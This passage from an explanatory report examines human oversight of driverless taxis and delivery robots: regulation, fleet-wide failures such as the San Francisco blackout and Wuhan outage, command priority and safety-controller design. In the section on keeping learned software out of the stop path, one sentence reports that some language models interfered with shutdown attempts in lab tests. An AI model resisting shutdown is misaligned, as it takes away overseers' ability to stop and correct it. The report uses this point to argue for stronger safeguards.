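They will not cover every robot either. AI in machinery generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law also requires an independent body to assess the product. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that functions which only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk. For example, AI that detects pedestrians so that the robot can brake is a safety component, but AI that chooses the quickest route normally isn't, unless its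 failure would endanger someone.

Driverless taxis were already on the list of products with their own sector's rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly either. But it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the software a patrol robot uses to identify people by their faces, because the AI Act lists such identification as a high-risk use in its own right.

### Germany's technical supervision

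Since 2021, German law has required every driverless road vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out how the law divides the work.

The vehicle must handle all driving in its approved area without constant supervision. If it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it goes into a minimal risk condition, proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data to judge them. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stay in or return to a minimal risk condition. It must also stay in or return to this condition if the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to the link.

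The supervisor decides what a stopped vehicle should do next, and the vehicle avoids collisions. This division fits the evidence on delay and attention well. The vehicle's duty to refuse dangerous orders protects people from a supervisor's mistakes, but only when the vehicle can recognise the danger, and the Waymo car beside the school bus apparently did not recognise it.

Germany has regulated remote driving separately since 2025. Ordinary remote driving depends on the driver's reactions, so the reasons for trusting a technical supervisor do not apply to a remote driver.

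### Oversight as accountability

Supporters of human oversight can accept everything above about reaction times and still argue that, besides helping to prevent collisions, oversight is needed because someone has to answer for what a robot does. A named person can explain a decision, stop the robot from repeating it and face legal consequences for negligence.

Human oversight leaves records that investigators can use after a collision to find out what request the vehicle sent, what the person saw and how they answered. Aurora records every remote session and links it to the employee's user account, and May Mobility adds its assistants' proposals to the vehicle's log.

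But a person with little control can take most of the blame. After the Tempe collision, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There was some basis for blaming her, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's unbroken attention during long and mostly uneventful drives, even though Mackworth's results had given reason to doubt this approach 70 years earlier.

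German law handles this better because compensation does not depend on finding an employee to blame. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. A technical supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty, which the injured person has to prove, whereas an ordinary driver has to disprove fault.

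Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but it requires more than an employee at a screen. The fleet company has to keep the records, give its staff the authority to take robots out of service and let outsiders check how the arrangement works. The seven companies have made outside checks harder by refusing to disclose how often their staff intervene.

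## When a whole fleet stops at once

A few dozen people can look after thousands of robots only because the robots normally need help at different times. But some events affect all of them at once. Driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025 after a power cut, and in Wuhan in March 2026 after a failure that nobody has publicly explained.

### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many robots at once. Fleets are prone to these failures because their robots usually share software, maps, a cloud service and a phone network, and all work in the same city. The event can affect robots that are in working order. For example, a blackout that turns off the traffic lights doesn't damage any driverless taxis, but they all have to cross intersections without signals.

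This kind of failure doesn't show up in averages. Suppose each of 800 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given evening. If the causes are unrelated, on most evenings the company rescues at most one car, and it will practically never have 100 stuck at once. Suppose instead that the only cause is a server that fails one evening in 1,000 and stops every car. The average is still 0.8 stuck cars per evening, but the company goes almost three years on average between failures, and each failure strands all 800 cars.

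Shared causes also weaken backups. If two phone networks are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if one outage in ten comes from something they share, such as a mast or the mains supply, both are down together at least 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

Stopping in place may be safe for one robot but unsafe for hundreds, because other people need a way around them. If an ambulance route uses 20 of a district's 1,000 street blocks and each stopped car closes one block, a single car stopped at random has a 2% chance of blocking the route, and the ambulance can then take the next street. If cars close 100 blocks at random, the chance that at least one is on the route rises to about 88%, and the next street may be closed too. Most stopped cars leave some room to pass, so the real risk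 is lower, but it also rises with the number of cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns. In some cases a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits in place for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests for confirmation arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

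The timeline below combines what Waymo and San Francisco told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis. Waymo's account comes from its reply to a judge's questions (Waymo, 2026), and the city's comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
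| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a Waymo car |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
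| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, attributed the surge to the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets just before 5 pm there in late December and unlit signals are harder to see at night.

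The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so they averaged about two events each. Some reports have mistaken the number of events for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled vehicles.

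More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. This figure is a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because a two-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop both count as resolved. The judge had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's reply gives no durations, and its representatives declined to give any at the hearing, SFCTA reports. The total may also exaggerate the problem because, according to Waymo, it includes waits in ordinary traffic, and only a review of each stop could confirm that the car needed help.

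Crews had to collect the remaining cars manually. Waymo told KQED that crews retrieved 62, while SFCTA counts at least 63. Some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two that firefighters or other emergency staff had moved, but SFMTA found records of at least four such incidents.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work. It also admits it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

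Waymo runs a hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. According to SFCTA, Waymo also blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow hotline, so the event that stranded the cars also slowed the hotline needed to get them moved. The hotline had already failed in a smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls. SFMTA says that Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

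Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that Waymo had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. The power company's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure" rather than faulty car software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Cooper conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

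### Whether the phone network failed too

Outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off from their remote assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This is plausible, because phone masts need electricity and their backup batteries often last only a few hours. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* reports that a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm the theory on the Monday after the blackout. But in its public account the next day and its filing in January, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention a network problem.

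A complete network failure is unlikely. Waymo says it directed its cars to pull over and park that evening, which it could hardly have done without a connection, and nearly all of the stopped cars eventually drove on. The documented cause is therefore the overload, though a patchy connection in some streets would fit the same facts and may have made it worse. Waymo could settle this by publishing how long requests took to reach its staff, separately from how long they then waited for an answer. The difference matters because extra staff cannot help a car that has no connection.

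In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the assistants may instead have answered, but the cars rejected their advice as unsafe. He was speculating before Waymo gave its explanation, and no evidence for this has appeared since.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took, so these figures are invented. Suppose that 800 cars share 20 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they clear 40 requests a minute. If a blackout raises demand to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute at first. At that rate, 200 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and a car joining the queue would wait five minutes for an answer.

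The size of the fleet limits the backlog, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If 800 moving cars send 60 requests a minute, each sends one about every 13 minutes. The backlog grows more slowly as more cars get stuck and fewer are left to send requests, so after ten minutes it is about 140 rather than 200. It levels off when about 533 cars are still moving, because they send only the 40 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The other 267, a third of the fleet, are stuck at any given moment, each for nearly seven minutes.

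The 20 assistants can keep about 533 cars moving, however large the fleet is. If the company buys more cars without hiring more assistants, each extra car on the road during a blackout adds one to the number stuck.

| Change to the example | Requests per minute at first | Requests the staff can answer per minute | Cars stuck once the queue levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 267 |
| Three times as many cars | 180 | 40 | 1,867 |
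| Each car needs help twice as often | 120 | 40 | 533 |
| Ten more assistants | 60 | 60 | A few dozen |
| Each car needs help half as often | 30 | 40 | About 15 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 30 | 40 | About 15 |

Stuck cars can make other cars need help more often. In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He warns that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. An assistant who answers a car boxed in by another robot spends 30 seconds without getting anything moving. The software should therefore put the car at the front of a jam first in the queue, which it can do only if it treats the fleet as one system.

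### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

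The police confirmed very little, giving a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and saying that nobody was injured. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the figure of more than 100 cars to the police, but other outlets attribute it to Chinese media. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, puts the number at 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) refers more cautiously to online videos of cars being hit from behind.

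The cars reportedly stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service. iFeng states this as fact without giving a source. A passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that an automated message in his car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. But a faulty software update could also have that effect.

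Lu's trip took nearly two hours instead of about 20 minutes. His car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. This suggests that the car could still drive, and that it had been standing in fast traffic because it was programmed to respond to the fault that way. If so, a default of driving to a safe spot and waiting there would have removed most of the danger, even without a connection. Zhu also thought the cars should ideally have pulled over.

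Passengers' experience of the emergency line varied. One pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another got through within seconds to an agent who mentioned a network fault and told him he could get out.

On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). By then, customers could book its cars again in some outer districts, where the roads are simpler than in the centre.

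China also stopped issuing permits for driverless vehicles in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The pause prevented all companies from adding cars, starting new trials or expanding to new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report, but reports that the authorities had ordered local governments to carry out inspections. Permits gradually resumed after an industry review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), which also cites unnamed sources.

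The pause gave every company a reason to care about its competitors' failures. But the authorities lifted the pause without publishing what went wrong in Wuhan, so other companies cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness. A draft national standard, finished in June, would at least require cars to handle a lost connection without remote help.

Lost connections have stopped groups of robotaxis before. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise taxis in San Francisco lost contact with a company server and stopped over a period of about 90 minutes, Wired reported. In August 2023, about ten Cruise taxis blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. Cruise said visitors to a music festival on the other side of the city had overloaded the phone network.

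### Waiting until the battery is empty

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), which cites the local station NBC Bay Area. It is not clear how much the cars contributed to the jam rather than just being caught in it.

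A robot uses energy while it waits for help, so it cannot wait indefinitely. Suppose a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts and its battery has 10 kilowatt-hours left. The car can wait for about three hours and 20 minutes, or much less if it has to save enough energy to drive back to a charger. Once the battery is empty, a remote assistant cannot get the car moving again.

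A long blackout makes this worse, because chargers fail together with the traffic lights. In December, Waymo's own facilities lost power two hours before the assistants fell behind. A fleet company therefore needs to keep enough charge in each car for a long wait and the drive to a depot outside the affected area. It can also keep cars with low batteries away from large planned events, such as the fireworks.

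### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request fewer confirmations. Jain said at the hearing that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to consult an assistant about dark traffic signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests.

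In the example, halving the requests prevents the backlog without extra staff, but it also removes a check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can manage without them. But Waymo has not said how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If that happened at one crossing in 1,000, then without the confirmations seven cars would have driven into a junction at the wrong moment that Saturday.

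The remedy has its own common-cause risk. If someone marks the wrong region, or the cars handle dark signals badly in fog, every car makes the same mistake. The remedy also covers only blackouts. After an earthquake, cars would need guidance on fallen cables, cracked roads and people directing traffic by hand, and no setting prepared in advance would cover them all.

### Reserve staff and backup connections

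Reserve staff who arrive quickly can deal with unforeseen questions. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail. Waymo says it can add assistants to meet demand, but Cooper could not tell the hearing how many it had added for such surges.

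If ten reserve assistants join the 20 in the example half an hour after the surge begins, they find about 240 cars waiting, and all 30 assistants need nearly another half hour to clear the backlog. If the reserves were ready from the start, there would be no serious backlog. Paying people to be ready for a rare event is expensive, although they could meanwhile do work they can drop at once, such as reviewing recorded trips.

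The hotline needs its own reserve staff, because a dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a car cannot wait in a general queue. California now requires companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds. The city's emergency and fire departments also want their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, which would keep cars away without a phone call. KQED reports that Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing.

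Independent networks help only when the connection fails, so they would not have helped an overloaded team of assistants. To survive a server failure like Cruise's in 2022, the company needs a second server in another data centre, with its own power supply. It should install each software update on the two servers on different days, so that a bad update does not disable both.

### Staggered fallbacks

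Designers can also keep the robots from all doing the same thing at once. If 100 taxis lose their link and each looks for the nearest free kerb, several may head for the same gap. At 6 metres per car, they need 600 metres of free kerb, which a busy district may not have in the evening. The company can reserve a different safe spot for each car in advance and update the list as the cars move, so that each car has a place to go when the link fails.

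Some cars can also finish their trips while others stop, if they can drive safely without the link. This spreads the demand for kerb space and tow trucks over a longer period. Staggering the stops doesn't help when a fault makes driving itself unsafe, such as a software error that prevents cars from detecting pedestrians. All affected cars then have to stop immediately, and the only way to limit their number is to have installed the software on a few cars first.

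Recovery also needs to be staggered. If every robot reconnects as soon as a server restarts, the flood of messages can bring it down again. Programmers usually prevent this by having each machine wait a random time before reconnecting. With 1,000 robots and random waits of up to 100 seconds, the server receives about ten connections a second instead of 1,000 at once.

For delivery robots, a mass stop is less serious in one respect, because two people can carry a 50 kg robot off a kerb ramp. But if 20 employees each collect one robot every 15 minutes, they need more than 12 hours to collect 1,000, so the stopping places selected by the robots' software determine who can use the sidewalk that night.

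### Withdrawing the fleet early

Suspending service at the first sign of trouble, as Koopman advises, is the best protection against unforeseen events because the company doesn't have to diagnose the problem first. In the example, the wait for an answer reaches one minute about two minutes after the surge begins. A company that stops accepting new trips and parks its empty cars at that point can cut demand before the streets fill up.

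Withdrawal has drawbacks too. Passengers may need the cars most when the trains have stopped, as one San Francisco resident found when he had to call an Uber to get to the airport. An unnecessary suspension also loses money, which tempts managers to wait for the power to come back. It is therefore better to set the threshold in advance than to leave the decision to someone under pressure to keep the service going.

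How the cars withdraw matters as much as when they do. A car returning to a depot has to cross more dark junctions and may send more requests. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, partly because the cars were still on the streets. Cars can avoid adding to the surge by parking nearby and returning later in small groups, as Waymo says its cars did that evening, but only if they can find a legal place to park without help.

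A withdrawal plan that works for 800 cars may fail for 3,000. Koopman and Cummings told Reuters that companies should meet additional permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet does, and joint exercises to test them. A company could start with a small exercise of its own, cutting the link to 20 empty cars early on a Sunday morning and recording where each one stops.

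## Which command wins when orders conflict

While Waymo cars blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout, the company's staff, city dispatchers, firefighters and the mayor were all trying to get them moved. A robot in public space can receive several conflicting orders within a second, so its designers have to decide in advance which one it follows.

### Who can give orders

| Source | Typical order | Power it should have |
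|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Follow this path at this speed | Propose motion |
| Safety controller | Brake | Veto motion, but never start it |
| Remote staff | Go round the cones | Propose motion, or stop the robot |
| Fleet company's server | End service and return to the depot | Propose motion, or stop many robots at once |
| Passenger or customer | Pull over, open the lid | Request a stop, and get out once the vehicle is stationary |
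| Bystander at the stop button | Stop | Stop the robot and keep it stopped |
| Police and firefighters | Stop, back up, let me drive | Stop the robot, or take over by hand |
| City, through a digital no-go zone | Leave this area | Limit where the robot may go |

A digital no-go zone, or geofence, is an area on an electronic map that robots must leave or avoid.

The fleet company can overrule its passengers. In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, reported apprehending two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo car. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the car's systems had detected the behaviour, and that the company disabled the car and called the police.

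Officials also give orders through channels that robots cannot read. During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, sent the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's co-chief executive and eventually received a thumbs-up, Wilkins reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (2026). Someone at the company still had to turn his messages into instructions for particular cars, and the thumbs-up did not confirm that any car had moved.

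### How a robot chooses

A fixed ranking of command sources is the simplest way to resolve conflicts, but it gives bad results. If remote staff outrank the planning software, their order to go forward overrides its decision to wait for a cyclist. Under the reverse ranking, staff cannot stop the robot from driving into wet concrete.

Ranking orders by their effect works better. Any authorised source can then stop the robot, and the robot moves only if one source has ordered it to move and no other source has ordered it to stop. Switches wired in series with a lamp work the same way, since opening any one of them turns the lamp off.

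Orders to move should expire, as approvals to cross a road do, but restrictions should last until someone lifts them. Otherwise, a no-go zone around a fire could reopen while the building is still burning. California DMV (2025) proposed such a rule, under which a zone stays closed until the agency that closed it allows travel to resume. An official may forget to reopen the zone, so the system should send reminders.

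Only one source at a time should be able to propose motion. If one assistant sends a robot left of a barrier and another sends it right, software that blends the two orders could steer it into the barrier. For a safe handover, the robot stops, the first person gives up control or their time runs out, and the second person confirms that they have taken over. Everyone else can still stop the robot. When a police officer takes the wheel of a driverless taxi, the remote staff should lose the power to move it until the officer hands it back.

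### The two-controller design

A safety controller can only veto a dangerous order if it checks the order before the motors receive it. One way to arrange this is the Simplex architecture, which pairs complex software with a simple, verified fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the normal driving. It can be complex and adaptive, and it does not have to guarantee safety.
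- The high-assurance controller is the fallback. It keeps the system safe, if necessary at the expense of performance.
- The decision module monitors the system and the orders from the high-performance controller, and switches to the fallback when an order is unsafe.

On a robot, the fallback and the decision module can both run on the safety controller.

The switching rule depends on the difference between a safe state and a recoverable one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it satisfies every safety limit, and "recoverable" if the fallback can also keep the system within those limits from then on. If the example robot is 20 cm from a bench at full speed, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet. But the robot needs 56 cm to brake, so the state is not recoverable and the switch to the fallback has to happen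 earlier.

Suppose the robot is driving towards the bench and the decision module checks its orders ten times a second:

1. The planning software orders full speed ahead.
2. The decision module calculates where the robot would be if it obeyed for a tenth of a second, which is 15 cm further on.
3. It calculates how much room the fallback would need from there. The robot would travel 30 cm in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act and 56 cm while braking, or 86 cm in total.
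4. If at least 86 cm would remain, the order goes through to the motors. Otherwise the fallback takes over and brakes.

When the bench is 105 cm away, the order goes through because obeying it would leave 90 cm. A tenth of a second later, obeying again would leave only 75 cm, so the fallback brakes the robot, which stops about 4 cm from the bench. The decision module then lets the robot reverse but allows only the slowest movements towards the bench.

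The robot needs a larger margin for people because they move. If a pedestrian is walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the fallback has to take over when they are about 2.6 metres apart. A robot with this rule would brake for nearly everyone it met on a narrow sidewalk. If the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the fallback doesn't have to take over until the pedestrian is about a metre away, so the planning software can avoid most interventions by slowing the robot early.

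In another form of the rule, the decision module calculates a vehicle's "reachable set", all the places it could get to within a short time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the fallback takes over if the vehicle's reachable set overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

A ground robot's fallback can be as simple as a brake, which never has to set the robot moving, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying. One example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them and pulling up. A sidewalk robot that must clear a crossing also needs a fallback that can move it, which is harder to verify in advance than a brake. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed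 that checks while the system runs can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the design guarantees safety only if the fallback and the decision module themselves run correctly. Giving each component its own fallback is also not enough, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), because components interact. For example, a speed that is safe on a straight path and a turn that is safe at low speed can together tip a robot over.

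The decision module also depends on its sensors. If they miss the bench, the module will pass an order to drive into it. The Simplex design protects people from bad decisions by the planning software, but not from a sensor failure that misleads both controllers.

### Keeping learned software out of the stop path

The stop path is the chain from the stop button to the motors. It should not run through learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can check every response such software might give, and an update can break one that used to work. Researchers have also reported that, in laboratory tests, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

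Learned software can trigger extra stops, for example when it recognises a raised palm or a shout of "stop". If it misses the signal, the button still works. But the software must not be able to delay or cancel a stop that a person has triggered.

### Encounters with police and firefighters

In several documented encounters, the problem was getting a stopped driverless taxi to move. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in Austin during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

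In California, the highway patrol gave traffic a clear order to turn round, but neither a Waymo car on the road nor its remote staff could carry it out. A Waymo employee told an emergency dispatcher about the problem and wanted officers to drive the car away, according to The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*.

In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion, as DeLatte reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (2026). The law firm Witherite Law Group reports that a remote employee first asked for the deputy's name, badge number and agency, though the firm has an interest in highlighting the delay. Some check is reasonable because anyone could claim to be a police officer, but it would be faster if the emergency dispatcher, whom the company can already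 identify, confirmed the officer's request.

Reaching Waymo can take much longer than checking a badge. Officials in Austin and San Francisco said it took up to three minutes to connect with the company, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Wilkins reports that calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to resolve problems with Waymo cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

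Other cars failed to recognise that they should stop or stay out. In July 2026, the head of America's road safety regulator warned developers of "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Some had driven through emergency scenes and ignored flares and traffic cones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). An Austin police lieutenant told PERF, an American police research organisation, that Cruise cars had kept approaching motorcycle officers directing traffic.

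On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway south of San Francisco to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to pass them. The officers blocked it with their patrol cars and never contacted the company, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Blocking worked because the car can avoid hitting a patrol car without understanding a police order.

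An incident in Phoenix two weeks later involved orders both to stop and to move. According to Waymo, police tape fell to the ground in front of an empty car, which then crept forward. An officer signalled it to stop, and it did, but he had to contact the company's support staff before it backed away. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* instead describes the car driving through the tape and getting stuck in the intersection.

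*Fast Company* examined hundreds of pages of records from public bodies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix for an investigation in late 2026. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, it found that Waymo cars had entered areas that the Austin police had closed. Officers there have learned to knock on an empty car's window to make it contact support. San Francisco's bus drivers recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city now uses geofences to keep the cars away from large events.

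These records do not show how often encounters go wrong, because nobody counts the ones that go smoothly. Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars between July 2024 and early March 2026, or about two a week, though some were probably minor, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). An independent review in 2024 found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals, as Hawkins reports in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*. But a car can pass such a review and still fail in a real emergency, where smoke, hoses and several people giving signals make the scene harder to interpret.

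Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of a Phoenix suburb, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff, the Los Angeles Times reports. Firefighters would then know what to do even when the car cannot interpret the scene.

### Should a stop always win?

The rule "stop always wins" works well when the sources disagree about whether a path is clear. It is harder to apply when the robot is in someone's way, as is the rule of stopping when in doubt.

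Suppose a delivery robot is standing on a kerb ramp. A police officer orders it to move so that an ambulance crew can bring up a stretcher, but a bystander is holding down the stop button because her scarf has wrapped round a wheel. The stop should override the officer's order, because moving would tighten the scarf, whereas staying still would delay the crew by a few seconds while the officer finds out why she is holding the button.

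If the bystander has no good reason to hold the stop button, the officer can tell her to let go and then reset it by hand, so the robot does not need to determine who is right. If the button jams, people can use the manual brake release and roll the robot aside. A taxi is too heavy to push far, so it needs controls that let an officer drive it.

Remote staff might order a robot forward while its sensors report a person ahead. The staff may be right, because the "person" could be a poster on a wall, but an outdated camera image or a blind spot could also have misled them. The safety controller's veto should override their order, since a mistaken veto usually causes only a delay.

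A mistaken veto can be dangerous, however, if it traps the robot on a railway track. The veto should therefore block only movement towards the reported person, so that the robot can still reverse off the track. If the sensors report people on both sides, the robot has to stay, and the staff must phone the railway. An override button would let staff move the robot when the sensors have mistaken a poster for a person, but sooner or later someone would use it when a person was actually there.

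The rule works least well when a city closes a zone while a robot is inside it. If robots treat the closure as an order to stop, every robot in the zone stays where fire crews need room. California's rules instead require vehicles already inside to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A closure should therefore count as an order to leave, which any stop order inside the zone can interrupt.

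Suppose the zone has a radius of 300 metres and the example robot is at its centre. The robot needs 200 seconds to leave by a straight route. The company has up to two minutes to pass on the order, so the robot may still be in the zone more than five minutes after the order is issued. A taxi at 25 miles an hour needs only about 27 seconds to leave, so for taxis most of the delay could come from the company.

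When a city closes a street because of a fire and orders robots out, the shortest way out may lead across a fire hose or towards the fire. If a robot has no clear route, it should pull aside and report its position. If an officer signals it to stop, it should stay despite the city's order, because the officer can see what is in front of it. A robot that has lost its link won't receive the closure order, so officers need a way to move it by hand.

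### Recording whose order the robot followed

After a collision, investigators need to know which orders the robot received, which one it followed and why it rejected the others. This invented log shows a disagreement between a remote assistant and the robot's safety controller:

| Robot's clock | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11.3 | Assistant 27 orders the robot forward | Accepted for five seconds |
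| 14:02:12.0 | Safety controller detects a person ahead | Robot brakes |
| 14:02:13.6 | Assistant 27 repeats the order | Rejected because of the safety controller's veto |
| 14:02:15.1 | Someone presses the stop button | Robot stays stopped until a manual reset |
| 14:02:19.8 | Assistant 27 repeats the order | Rejected because of the stop button |

If the log left out rejected orders, investigators would see only that the robot stopped correctly, and not that an employee had twice tried to drive it towards a person.

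The robot should number log entries in order of arrival and timestamp them all with its own clock. Otherwise, if the control centre's clock is a second fast, an order that arrived before the stop could appear to have arrived after it. The log should also record when the sender issued each order, to show whether the link delayed it.

The log needs little storage. At 200 bytes an entry and ten entries a second, a robot produces about 173 megabytes a day, so a 64-gigabyte memory card holds about a year of entries. Camera images need far more space, but the robot can save only those from the minute before and the minute after a stop. The recorder should have its own small power reserve, because the last entries before a battery failure may be the most important.

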